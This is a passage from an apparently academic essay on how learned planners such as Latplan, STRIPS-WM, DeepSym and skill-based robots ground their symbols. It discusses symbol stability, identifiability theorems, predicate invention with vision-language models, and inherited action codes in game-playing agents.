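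In the first version of Latplan, Asai and colleagues used this method on an arrangement that needs the full 31 moves. Latplan found a shortest solution for the digit tiles and for two cut-up photographs. But they had supplied every legal move as a pair of pictures, so the result shows that the propositions were good enough for planning, not that the system had worked out the rules.

Most of the code's 2^300 bit combinations match no real state of the puzzle, but the decoder will produce an image for any of them. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (Takata and Fukunaga, 2023) shows a Latplan solution in which one picture contains two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, 3 or 6. In the paper's experiments, the learned 8-puzzle allowed as many as 125 moves from a single state, while the real puzzle never allows more than four. The planner that produced the flawed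 solution worked correctly, because every step was legal under the description it received.

### Three limits

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks and four pegs it has only 256 states, but the final version of Latplan found no valid plan for any of the 20 problems Asai and colleagues tested at that size. It also found none when they added pegs or a fifth disk. With three disks and nine pegs, 12 of 20 plans were valid. The first version had solved a four-disk problem in 15 moves, but there too it had received every legal move in advance.

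They suspect the cause is that the smallest disk rarely appears in the top row of the picture. It does so only when all four disks are on one peg, which happens in 4 of the 256 states, so a network that always paints the top row grey is almost always right. The explanation is plausible, since a loss that adds up pixel errors gives little weight to a small detail that seldom appears, however much it matters to the puzzle. But they also mention other possible causes, such as too few training pictures, and don't settle the question.

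Takata and Fukunaga kept the same network but changed the search. Their planner decodes each state it considers into a picture and searches first from those whose overall pixel statistics are closest to the goal picture's, because moving a piece shouldn't create or destroy any part of the scene. This produced many more valid plans for both the sliding puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. So at least some of the failures occurred because the planner went through impossible states when the learned model also contained a legal route.

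Latplan also depends on how the tiles look. Every picture of the 8-puzzle uses the same image of a 7, so the network could succeed in training without learning what different sevens have in common. Asai and colleagues expect the system to fail if someone rotates or shifts the digit, or writes it in a different hand, though they would like it to solve a puzzle scrawled on a napkin. Harnad's detector for "horse" would have to cope with far more variation.

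The third limit is that Latplan's bits describe the whole picture rather than particular blocks or tiles, so anyone who adds a fifth block to Blocksworld has to retrain the system from scratch.

### What the bits stand for

Latplan's bits depend on the images, and no person named them. Asai and colleagues say that the network determines what each bit means, and that this need not match any human notion. But people still selected the puzzles, wrote the program that draws the training pairs, and set the prior and the number of bits. They also assumed that each picture shows everything relevant and that an action always has the same result. The encoder's layers also build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

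None of these choices defines a tile or a gap for the network, so they seem to satisfy the weaker version of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, which permits biases and goals.

The tuning is harder to defend. For their planning results, Asai and colleagues picked the settings that gave the most valid plans on each puzzle, as judged by a handwritten program. For the sliding puzzles, this program cuts each picture into a grid, matches the pieces against the known tiles, and checks that the only change is a swap between the gap and a neighbour. In effect, it contains the concepts that Latplan is supposed to do without. When Takata and Fukunaga trained the 8-puzzle model with 60 combinations of settings, only three gave correct plans of the shortest possible length for all 20 test problems. They point out that nobody could tune the system this way in an unfamiliar environment, where no such checker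 exists.

The checker determined which networks' categories counted as the result, but it didn't create the categories, because it never trained a network. A network chosen by its training loss alone would meet the weaker condition more clearly, but Asai and colleagues warn that a good loss doesn't guarantee good plans.

Selection-based theories imply different meanings for the bits in different versions of Latplan. The first version fits the earlier example of a unit that means "black square in the corner", because training rewarded its state autoencoder only for redrawing pictures. In the later versions, training also rewards bits that help predict the result of a move. This brings their meaning closer to what matters in the puzzle, but only partly, because a bit can still mean "black square" as long as other bits distinguish the two cases.

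All of this assumes that we should look for meaning in single bits. The code uses 225 bits where 18 would be enough, so the information that tile 7 is in the corner may be spread over dozens of them. The whole row of bits can then represent an arrangement quite reliably even if no single bit represents anything a person could describe. That would be enough for Müller's easy problem, since the code helps the system solve puzzles. Harnad's scheme requires much more, because "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes" only if each of those words already has a meaning.

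### Predicates without names

The versions of Latplan described so far date from 2018 to 2022. Later work has tried to give its symbols more structure, for example by learning predicates, which are symbols with slots for objects, such as "left-of(*a*, *b*)". A predicate keeps its meaning when it is applied to a new pair of objects. Asai (2019), in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images*, built an autoencoder that learns predicates.

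The network receives a list of objects, each described by a row of numbers. One part learns to pick out two objects at a time, and another returns true or false for each predicate applied to that pair. Several copies of this unit run side by side. They pick different pairs but use the same predicates, so a predicate has to be useful for many pairs. A decoder then rebuilds all the objects from the resulting true-or-false values.

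On a simplified 8-puzzle, the smallest accurate network used 54 propositions with two-place predicates and 90 with predicates that applied to only one object. An ordinary state autoencoder used the minimum of 18, but it had more than ten times as many weights because it learned every proposition separately.

The predicates have numbers instead of names, and people have to guess their meaning from examples. One was true when both tiles were in the last row and the first was to the left of the second. Another was true when the first tile was in a particular corner and the second was anywhere in the middle row, a relation that probably no language has a word for. Examples can also fit more than one meaning. Asai imagines a predicate that is true of a monkey and a banana, which might mean "eating" or "holding".

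The system learned without help how objects relate to one another, but it was given the objects and did not learn what counts as one. In the simplified puzzle, each object's row of numbers already contained the tile's number and coordinates, so the network never had to find a tile in an image. In a more realistic test with blocks, it received an image of each block along with the block's position.

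### Symbols that explain what a robot can do

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) went back to propositions but dropped the decoder. Its system learns from pictures taken before and after a robot's action, along with the action's number. A network first sorts the pictures into discrete states by learning to predict the next state from the current one and the action. The network never has to redraw a picture, so its training does less to preserve details that make no difference to the robot.

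A constraint solver then searches for a set of true-or-false propositions that would explain the data. Each action must have fixed preconditions and effects that fit every observed move. If an action never appears in a state, the solver provisionally treats it as impossible there. Many sets of propositions can satisfy these constraints, so the solver selects those with the fewest exceptions, and then those with the shortest lists of effects and preconditions. Finally, a second network learns to predict from new pictures whether each chosen proposition is true.

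With real photographs of a dinner table, the first network split 71 true states into 111, presumably because it treated some irrelevant visual differences as important. The solver merged them back into 71. The system solved every test problem on these photographs and did better than a version of Latplan that Ajith and Chamzas adapted to use the same action numbers.

This changes what a selection-based theory implies about the gap and the night-sky tile. No tile ever slides into a cell that already holds one, even a dark one. Explaining this requires propositions that distinguish the gap from the dark tile, even if the two look almost the same in the pictures. The system keeps these propositions because they mark where a move is possible, so their meaning is much closer to "gap" than to "black square".

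People supply the action numbers, though, and their list of actions had probably already divided the table into objects and places before any learning began. The simulated table has five objects and seven places to put them, which makes 35 combinations. The robot has 70 actions, as it would if it could pick up or put down each object in each place, and the system used 35 propositions. Like Latplan, the system needs new data when the set of objects changes. In simulation, it also couldn't recover when the robot left something between two known places.

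### Predicates with borrowed names

Other recent systems get their predicates from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. In *TANDEM* (2026), such a model invents a predicate when the robot's existing vocabulary can't describe a step that a person has to perform for it by remote control. Each predicate has a name, such as "IsOpen(x)", and a plain-language definition, such as "x is open". The model uses the same definition to judge from a picture whether a box is open.

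*ExoPredicator* (2025) adds a selection step. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes candidate predicates, and the system keeps the set that best helps a planner find, with little computation, plans that resemble successful demonstrations. The predicates' names are still human words. Their usefulness for planning is a limited test of grounding, because the project simplified perception to concentrate on learning the planning model.

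*PDDL-ART* (2026) deals with tasks in which an object looks the same at the start and at the end, such as a mechanic's inspection of a part. Latplan can't represent whether the part has been inspected, because it computes its bits from one picture at a time and identical pictures get identical bits. In *PDDL-ART*, a vision-language model writes the planning description from a demonstration and a description of the task. It is supposed to identify the predicates that no camera could show, and it has to use other tools for those.

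A language model's guess about a predicate can also be wrong for a particular robot. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model only for a first guess at how each action would change a predicate. These guesses become provisional labels for training a classifier on demonstrations. If the classifier can't fit the labels, the high loss is a sign that the guess may be wrong, and the language model proposes another. This method had two to four times the success rate of methods that rely on prompting alone, and learned three to four times faster than methods that start from the data alone. People still supplied the predicates for goals and for fixed properties such as colour. The method checks the language model's guesses against data, whereas in *TANDEM* the model both invents the predicate and judges whether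 it is true.

A predicate like "IsOpen" is parasitic even under the weaker version of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because people had already decided what "open" means and the model learned the word from them. This also makes the predicate useful. Someone who reads the plan can understand it and point out a mistake, because calling a closed box open is wrong by the ordinary meaning of the word. Bit 137 in Latplan has no ordinary meaning, so a reader can't judge it wrong in the same way.

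But the model may not apply the word as a reader would. If a lid is slightly ajar, the model has to classify the box as either open or closed. The plan will show only "IsOpen(box)", not how far open the lid must be for the model to count the box as open.

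## Whether learned symbols keep one meaning, and what planning needs

A planner can work with symbols that no person understands, as long as they are consistent. If the symbol "z17" is true of an arrangement of tiles, it has to be true whenever the camera records that arrangement. Asai and colleagues call a symbol stable when its referent stays the same for the same observation, and for observations that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as camera noise.

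Latplan's bits can be unstable for two reasons. If a bit's number *l* is close to zero, the network's random noise can flip the bit even when the picture stays the same, so Latplan drops that noise after training. The picture can also vary, for instance when wind shakes the camera, and a slight change in the pixels may move *l* across zero.

These flips don't show in the reconstructed pictures because the decoder learns to give unreliable bits almost no weight. It can reconstruct a picture very accurately while some of the bits change at random, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the symbols are stable.

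### One arrangement with several codes

A planner treats two states as the same only if all their bits match. It records the states it has visited so that it doesn't search from them again. If three bits are unstable, a single arrangement of the tiles can have up to eight codes, and the planner may search from each as if it were a new state.

Unstable bits can also leave the planner with no path from the start to the goal. Suppose the picture of the solved puzzle has the code 0110, but the last move of every solution leads to 0111, and the decoder ignores the last bit. Both codes produce the same picture, but the planner never reaches 0110. Early Latplan experiments worked around this by decoding and re-encoding each state several times to collect the different codes for it. This is slow, and an ordinary planner can't do it because it has no access to the pictures. Using fewer bits would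 leave fewer unused ones that could flip, but a network with too few bits can't redraw the pictures, and finding the right number takes many training runs.

*Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* reports a test in which the system received every legal move in advance as a pair of clean pictures, so it had no rules left to learn. With 100-bit codes, it solved all 100 problems when the pictures of the start and goal were clean, but only 6 when they were noisy. The searches ended within a fraction of a second because no path connected the codes for the start and the goal, not because the planner ran out of time.

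Adding a penalty for each true bit during training raised the score on noisy pictures from 6 to 33. On the digit version of the 8-puzzle, the average variance of the bits under noise fell from 0.0086 to 0.0000037, while the reconstruction error stayed below 0.0001 with and without the penalty. The penalty also reduced repeated searching. In a version of Latplan that had to learn the moves, the planner examined fewer states with the penalty in 172 of the 238 problems it solved both ways.

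### Why unused bits should be false

The final version of Latplan achieves this by lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.1. To see why this works, write *ε* for the prior and split up the logarithms in the penalty *D* from the state autoencoder's loss, for a bit that is true with probability *q*. The terms *q* log *q* and (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*) add up to −*H*(*q*), where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how random the bit is. Collecting the rest gives

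*D* = −*H*(*q*) + *q* log((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) − log(1 − *ε*)

With the usual prior of 0.5, the middle term is zero and the last is constant, so training can lower the penalty only by raising the entropy. If the decoder doesn't use a bit, training therefore pushes *l* toward zero, where a tiny change in the picture can flip the bit.

With a prior of 0.1, the middle term is 2.197*q* and the last is 0.105. An undecided bit now has a penalty of −0.693 + 1.099 + 0.105 = 0.511 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, while a bit fixed at false has a penalty of 0.105. The penalty is zero at *q* = 0.1, where *l* is about −2.2. Noise in the picture would therefore have to raise *l* by about 2.2 to flip an unused bit.

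The first version of Latplan used a prior of 0.5 and still worked, partly because of a programming error. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* reports that a wrong sign in the code made training increase the penalty for departing from this prior instead of reducing it, which pushed the bits away from randomness. With the correct sign, the bits in the digit puzzle varied about ten times as much under noise.

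Stability alone is not enough. A network that sets every bit to false for every picture is perfectly stable but useless for planning.

### How much the planner gained

Asai and colleagues compared the two priors on seven sets of 40 problems, one for each of their six picture puzzles and a second 8-puzzle set with random goals. They ran each problem with clean pictures and again with clearly visible noise that left the scene recognisable. The table gives the number of valid plans, out of 280, for the final version of Latplan. The search methods differ in how they estimate the distance to the goal, and blind search makes no estimate.

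| Search method | Clean, prior 0.1 | Clean, prior 0.5 | Noisy, prior 0.1 | Noisy, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 247 | 242 | 233 | 229 |
| LAMA | 212 | 192 | 182 | 175 |
| Landmark-cut | 213 | 204 | 197 | 198 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 256 | 248 | 238 | 236 |

The lower prior did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but mostly by a small margin. It also lost more plans to noise than the usual prior did, whichever search method the planner used. With merge-and-shrink, for example, it lost 18 plans and the usual prior lost 12. If resistance to noise were its main benefit, it should have lost fewer. Each figure adds up the best result for each puzzle from up to 30 combinations of settings, so differences of a few plans mean little. Both priors may have done well because the final system trains on pictures with added noise, which probably makes the bits steadier under either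 one.

The gap was wider in the preceding version of Latplan. With merge-and-shrink, the lower prior gave 213 valid plans on clean pictures, and the higher prior gave 188. The whole difference came from LightsOut and Sokoban.

The lower prior affected plan length more clearly. In the final version, again with merge-and-shrink and clean pictures, every valid plan for the standard 8-puzzle problems was as short as possible, compared with 79% under the usual prior. In Sokoban, the figures were 97% and 78%. The other puzzles showed little or no difference, and noise hardly changed any of these rates. Asai and colleagues suggest that some actions alter bits that don't affect the picture, and the planner then needs extra moves to change them back. Under the lower prior, there were also fewer problems in which the planner searched every reachable state without finding the goal. This is direct evidence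 that fewer starting states were cut off from the goal.

### When a symbolic step matches a real one

For a plan to work, the effects of its actions must also be right. Let *f* be the encoder, *x* a picture of the puzzle before a move, and *x′* a picture after it. If *a* is the symbolic action for that move, then

*a*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x′*)

Applying an action to the code of one state must give the code of the real next state. Asai and colleagues treat this as a form of symbol stability, because a bit has to mean the same thing whether the encoder computes it from a picture or the planner computes it from an action.

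If the condition holds in every state where the description allows the action, it also holds for a sequence of actions, so the code at the end of the plan is the code of the state the puzzle will be in. If the condition fails at one step, the planner works out the rest of the plan from a state the puzzle isn't in.

Even a small error rate per bit can make a plan unreliable. Suppose a code uses 225 bits and each predicted bit has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. A single step then has about an 80% chance of being entirely correct, and a 14-step plan has about a 4% chance. Some errors would affect only bits that the decoder ignores, so the decoded pictures might still look right. But the planner uses all the bits to decide which actions are possible and whether it has reached the goal.

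Latplan's training penalises differences between the code predicted for the next picture and the code of the picture actually observed. This covers only the moves in the training data, and nothing ensures that the two codes will also match for states Latplan has never seen. Asai and colleagues show that Latplan would never produce an impossible state or move if its learned probabilities matched the true ones exactly, but they acknowledge that training doesn't achieve an exact match in practice.

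A planner's guarantees therefore apply only to the description it receives. With merge-and-shrink, the planner always returns a shortest plan according to that description. In the experiments with the final version and the lower prior, it found 270 plans, of which 256 were valid in the real puzzles. The shortest possible length was not known for Blocksworld problems, but of the 223 valid plans for the other puzzles, only 167 were as short as possible. For the standard 8-puzzle problems, only 6 of 39 were. These figures come from the settings that produced the highest number of valid plans, whereas the 100% rate for the 8-puzzle came from settings chosen to produce the highest number of shortest plans. The planner's guarantee held under both settings, so the difference came entirely from the learned description.

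The match condition is also not enough alone, because it always holds if every picture has the same code and no action changes that code. The code must also distinguish states whose differences matter to the task.

### Different symbols for the same pictures

Even a code that is stable, informative and correct about every move may not be the only possible one. For example, suppose all four on/off combinations of two lights in LightsOut are equally common. One network might learn the propositions "light 1 is on" and "light 2 is on". Another might learn "light 1 is on" and "exactly one of the two is on". In both pairs, each proposition is true half the time, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A decoder can draw the same pictures from either pair, so the pictures alone give no reason to prefer one.

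A code is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it up to harmless renaming, which for bits means reordering them or swapping true and false. Replacing "light 2 is on" with "exactly one of the two lights is on" is more than a harmless renaming, because any rule about light 2 now has to mention two propositions. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also defines a weaker form of identifiability, in which each group of learned variables corresponds to a group of true ones. In the 8-puzzle, a group of bits might then correspond to a tile even if no single bit does.

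A trained network is stable if it assigns the same symbols to a scene each time it sees it. Symbols are identifiable if any two networks trained on the same pictures must learn the same ones. Both networks in the LightsOut example could be perfectly stable and still learn different symbols.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind for continuous factors. Suppose two or more independent factors, such as an object's position and brightness, determine each picture. There are then infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that each depend on all the old ones, but together have the same overall distribution as the old ones.

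The simplest case is a pair of independent factors *z*₁ and *z*₂ that follow the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The mixtures (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A decoder given these mixtures can first undo the mixing and then produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A network that separates the original factors mixes the alternative ones, and the pictures alone can't determine which set is the true one. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, even unlimited data wouldn't help. The learner needs either some supervision or built-in assumptions that suit the data.

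The assumptions in common use at the time were not enough to separate the factors reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven sets of images, and scored how well each network separated the known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Adding the strength of the method's main penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. None of the scores they could compute without labels reliably identified the networks that separated the factors well. Settings that worked on one set of images beat randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time, even when the same measure of separation was used for both sets.

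### Does a necessary bias supply the meaning?

The theorem supports Taddeo and Floridi's claim that a network needs suitable biases to learn a category such as "quadruped animal" without labels. It doesn't prove their further claim that the category then comes from the designers. "Exactly one of the two lights is on" is as definite a statement about the world as "light 2 is on". If a network learns the first of these, its symbol has a referent, though perhaps not the one a person would have picked.

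The experiments give Taddeo and Floridi better support. If nobody can recognise the good networks without labels, designers who want human categories have to use labels to choose among them, much as Latplan's designers used a handwritten checker. A planner doesn't need human categories and can use either description of the lights, provided the actions match.

### What the newer theorems can recover

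Recent proofs avoid the 2018 result by assuming more about the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without a decoder. LeJEPA gives neighbouring video frames similar codes, while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian so that the encoder can't give every frame the same one. The paper assumes that the factors are independent and Gaussian, that their distribution doesn't change over time, and that each factor changes from frame to frame by a fixed rule plus random noise.

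Under these assumptions, the best possible code is the true set of factors up to a rotation or reflection, because distortions are harder to predict. If a factor has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, the quadratic part of a distorted code has a correlation of only 0.81, and the cubic part about 0.73. Training for similarity therefore removes both. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds that meet their other assumptions, only those with Gaussian factors give this guarantee.

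A rotation can still mix position with brightness in every variable. This is harmless for some planning. Klindt and colleagues prove that the rotated code gives the same best plan at the same cost if rotation doesn't change the costs, as when they depend only on the state's distance from the centre. Rotation is not harmless in the same way for a symbolic precondition such as "the corner is empty", because it refers to one particular fact about the state. A planner like Latplan needs short descriptions of actions, and these depend on how the code divides the state.

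Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, showed how to remove the remaining rotation. Their method counts the pixels each variable affects and searches for the rotation with the lowest total. Suppose position affects pixels 1 and 2, and colour affects pixels 2 and 3, for a total of four. After a rotation that mixes them, each variable affects all three pixels, and the total is six. The search provably recovers each factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel out. One factor's set may contain another's, so a factor such as lighting can affect the whole scene.

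In tests on encoders trained on pixels, the method did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When two factors affected the same pixels, the method recovered them as a pair but couldn't separate them, as the theorem implies. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes.

Zheng and colleagues call their condition mild, but scenes with moving objects may often violate it. The theorem counts a pixel as affected by a factor if the factor changes it in any appreciable share of scenes. Two objects that can both move across the whole image therefore affect the same pixels, and so do two tiles that can reach every cell of the 8-puzzle. But the contents of two different cells affect different pixels, so the condition suits a description of the puzzle by cell better than one by tile. The practical method also takes into account how strongly each variable affects the pixels in each sampled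 scene, and may separate some objects that the theorem doesn't cover. Neither theorem applies directly to Latplan, because both assume continuous Gaussian factors and Latplan's bits are only true or false.

Other results rest on different assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers hidden causes and the relations between them from data collected in several environments. The causal mechanisms must differ enough between environments, and the process that turns causes into observations must stay the same. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allow noise that depends on the hidden factors. They prove that the factors can be recovered exactly if this noise is limited and each factor affects few enough observations, and that they can be recovered approximately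 as a group in less favourable cases.

Training with labels doesn't guarantee that an encoder recovers the true factors either. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that the best supervised encoder outputs a linear mixture of the true factors if it has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. With fewer dimensions, recovery generally fails unless further conditions hold, such as only a few factors being active at a time.

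Tests of such claims also depend on how the learned variables are scored. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that a standard score, which matches each learned variable to the true factor it correlates with best, can wrongly reach 0.97 out of 1 when the true factors are correlated. Zheng and colleagues used this score, but the problem is less serious for them because their theory assumes independent factors. In real scenes, factors are often correlated. For example, large objects tend to be heavy, so a variable that tracks size could get a high score for weight.

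## Agents that are given their action symbols by a simulator

Latplan is unusual in learning its action symbols as well as its propositions. Of the 21 earlier methods that Asai and colleagues compared it with, 18 start with a list of actions that somebody else drew up. The best-known programs that rely on such a list are agents that learn to play video games, rather than planners.

### Pixels in, joystick codes out

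In the Arcade Learning Environment, a program receives the screen as an array of pixels and chooses one number from a fixed list. Each number stands for a joystick direction, a button press or a combination of the two. The simulator carries out the move, then returns the next screen and any points scored.

The deep Q-network, which DeepMind researchers applied to these games in 2015, has one output for each code. The output *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates how many points the program will score in future if it sees the screen *s*, sends the code *a* and plays well from then on. The program usually sends the code with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in order to explore. If the simulator returns the reward *r* and the new screen *s′*, training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward

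*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

The maximum is over all codes *a′*, and the constant *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less.

Asai and colleagues say that a system like this avoids symbol grounding because it gets its action symbols from the simulator and works directly with sub-symbolic states, without having to turn the screen into propositions such as "the ball is to the left of the paddle".

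### Shuffling the codes

A thought experiment shows how little the codes themselves contribute. Suppose that in a bat-and-ball game, code 3 moves the paddle right and code 4 moves it left, and someone swaps the two before training. The network will learn to play just as well. Its outputs start with random weights, so none of them favours a particular direction, and training gives a high value to whichever code brings the paddle under the ball. If *π*(*a*) is the new code for the movement that *a* used to produce, the correct values simply change places:

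*Q*_new(*s*, *π*(*a*)) = *Q*_old(*s*, *a*)

If someone swaps the codes after training instead, the paddle moves away from the ball, and the agent fails until it retrains. Yet nearly everything it has learned is still right, including where the paddle should go. Swapping the network's code 3 and code 4 outputs would restore its play at once.

The agent learns nothing from the name "left" in the simulator's manual. The simulator's program determines what each action code does, and the agent can discover this only from what happens when it uses the code.

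Some agents do get information from the codes. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for problems with as many as 10³⁶ possible actions, far too many for a network to have an output for each. One network proposes a point in a continuous space, the program samples actions whose numbers lie near that point, and a second network picks the best of them. If the actions are prices, the method can use the fact that neighbouring numbers have similar effects. An agent that relies on this order gets part of its knowledge of the actions from whoever numbered them, and shuffling the numbers before training would destroy that information. Hoppe and colleagues prove a guarantee for lists whose order matches the meaning of the actions. For other lists, such as a catalogue of products, they have good experimental results but no guarantee.

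### Solved, avoided or inherited

One could argue that the Atari agent has solved the grounding problem for its codes. Code 3 moves the paddle whether or not anyone interprets it, and the agent sends it because of what happened on earlier occasions. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) offer some support for this view in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*. They argue that action and the understanding of action came before symbols in evolution. In their view, a creature that can make something happen on purpose, by first ensuring the conditions for it, already understands the action to some extent. They contrast this with the jellyfish, which stings whatever touches its tentacles, pulls it in and eats it. This behavior matters greatly to the jellyfish's survival, but they assume that the animal has no inkling of what it is doing.

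The deep Q-network lies somewhere in between. It learns from consequences and can chase the ball from many positions, but it stores an estimate of the points each code will earn, not a description of what the code does. If the rules changed so that hitting the ball lost points, the codes would still move the paddle the same way, but the agent's estimates would be wrong. A planner with descriptions of the actions would only need a new goal. There is a stronger case that agents know what their codes do if they also learn to predict the next state.

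Asai and colleagues' word "avoids" fits the Q-network better. Its codes work more like nerve signals than like words. The network never combines them into statements or looks up what they refer to, so they don't form a symbol system in Harnad's sense. After the swap, code 3 has a different effect, but it isn't false. However, a program can avoid the problem this way only if it doesn't reason about its actions. To plan, it has to represent when each action is possible and what that action changes.

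The agent also inherits its action symbols, because somebody else decided what counts as one action. The joystick, for example, has eight directions rather than every possible angle. These ready-made symbols are parasitic by Asai and colleagues' standard.

Giving an agent the action "left" seems defensible, because every agent starts with some kind of body. Taddeo and Floridi's ban on outside meaning allows a robot to have motors, and a joystick is not much more than a motor. The same defence doesn't seem to work for "pick up the bottle", because whoever programmed that action had already distinguished bottles from everything else. The more an agent's actions presuppose about the world, the more meaning it inherits from its programmers. This matters most for systems that use the actions they are given to work out symbols for states.

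### Symbols for where a skill can start and end

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) derives a robot's state symbols from its skills. A skill consists of a control program, a stopping condition, and the set *I* of states in which the robot can start it. A proposition names a test that the robot can run on its sensor data, and therefore also the set of states that pass the test. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and "not" to everything outside a set.

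They then ask what a planner needs to know. Suppose the robot is in one of the states in a set *Z* and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be certain of starting skill 1 only if every state in *Z* belongs to *I*₁. Let *Z*₁ contain every state the robot might be in afterwards. It can be certain of starting skill 2 only if all of these belong to *I*₂. The plan is therefore feasible exactly when

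*Z* ⊆ *I*₁ and *Z*₁ ⊆ *I*₂

Each skill added to a plan adds one condition. The conditions depend only on the sets of states where the robot begins, where each skill can start and where each skill can leave the robot. Symbols for these sets are therefore enough to decide whether any plan is feasible. They are also necessary, because any other correct test must give the same answers for every pair of successive skills.

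*Z*₁ can depend on exactly where the robot started. In the worst case, each starting state leads to a different, arbitrary result, and no short list of symbols can describe the skill. The theory works best for skills that lead to the same set of end states from any starting state. Each of these skills needs only two symbols, one for its start states and one for its end states. The planner can draw a graph with an arrow from one skill to another whenever all the end states of the first are start states of the second, and a path through this graph is a feasible plan. The robot can search the graph without its sensor tests, but it still needs them to recognise its current state.

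Other skills change only part of the state. When tile 7 slides into the top left corner of the 8-puzzle, only the pixels of two cells change. The result of "slide up" depends on which tile moves and where, so the program first has to divide the skill into cases that each have a fixed result. The four slides have 192 cases in total, because there are eight tiles and each can move between neighbouring cells in 24 ways. With clean pictures, the derivation would produce one symbol for each piece in each cell, such as "the corner shows tile 7". A person would probably write the same 81 propositions. Latplan, which started without a list of slides, learned propositions that may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

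### A robot, a bottle and a light switch

Konidaris and colleagues tested a probabilistic version of the theory on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. They programmed its skills, which included driving to either container, opening and closing them, turning a switch, and picking up and putting down the bottle. Over 167 attempts, the robot recorded depth images, its position, its joint angles and which skills it could start.

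It derived its symbols and 12 descriptions of actions from these data. One symbol was true when the robot stood at the cupboard, and another when its arms were in their resting position. No symbol recorded whether the bottle was in the cupboard. Such a symbol would have been redundant, because the bottle had to be in the cupboard if it was in neither the cooler nor the gripper.

An ordinary planner found plans for the two test problems in 5 and 4 milliseconds. To fetch the bottle from the cooler, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off a lamp that interfered with its camera, opened the cupboard, and only then went back for the bottle. This order was necessary because the robot couldn't open the cupboard while holding the bottle, and the open cupboard door would have blocked the switch. Konidaris and colleagues hadn't programmed either constraint into the skills.

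One of the action descriptions the robot learned also includes a false effect, a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch. An error in compressing the images from a single attempt caused this.

The robot can detect such a mistake by checking the description's prediction, without asking what a person would mean by the symbols. Similarly, the symbol for where a skill can start is wrong if it applies to a state where the skill can't start. The robot's own abilities therefore determine whether the symbol is correct.

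But people gave the robot its skills, and a skill for opening the cupboard already assumes that there is a cupboard that can be open or shut. The robot worked out which distinctions its skills required, but people had largely determined those distinctions by choosing the skills. Konidaris and colleagues also chose the practice actions by hand to cover the situations evenly. They attached printed markers to the bottle and handles so that the skills could find them, although the robot didn't use the markers to learn its symbols.

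### Objects grouped by what happens to them

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to learn symbols for objects. A simulated robot arm pokes spheres, cubes, cylinders and cups from the front, side and top, and records how they move and the force it senses. The encoder *f* turns a depth image of an object *o* into two bits. The decoder *g* predicts the effect *e* from these bits and the action *a*. Training reduces the squared difference between *g*(*f*(*o*), *a*) and *e*. Two objects therefore need different bits only if the robot's actions affect them differently.

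The two bits give four categories, here called A to D. Ahmetoglu and colleagues compared them with the categories of an autoencoder that also had two bits but was trained to reconstruct the depth images. The table shows the category that most objects of each kind fell into, averaged over ten training runs.

| Object | Most common category in DeepSym | Most common category in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
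| Sphere | A (99.9%) | A (60.6%) |
| Cube | B (99.9%) | A (37.4%) |
| Upright cylinder | B (99.9%) | A (44.0%) |
| Cylinder on its side | C (93.0%) | A (44.7%) |
| Cup | D (100.0%) | A (86.5%) |

Cubes and upright cylinders look different in the depth images, but they are in the same category because they respond the same way to every poke. At first, the categories did not distinguish objects by size, since size made little difference to the effects of poking. Ahmetoglu and colleagues then added an action for stacking one object on another, and another bit to describe pairs of objects. This bit came to encode, among other things, whether a cup was larger than the object above it, which determines whether the object drops inside.

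The symbols were useful for planning. On 20 random tower-building problems, the planner found a feasible plan for 95%, and the robot succeeded in 70%. When a network instead learned a continuous code and a separate program divided it into groups, the figures were 25% and 15%. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had to add some predicates by hand, such as those that count the objects in a tower.

They also tried the method on the 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, and gave the network the four slides as its actions. The network had to predict how the pixels would change after a single slide, which depends only on the position of the gap and the tiles next to it. There are 3,248 such combinations, so 12 bits are enough to distinguish them. The network had 13 bits, and its nine most common codes recorded only where the gap was.

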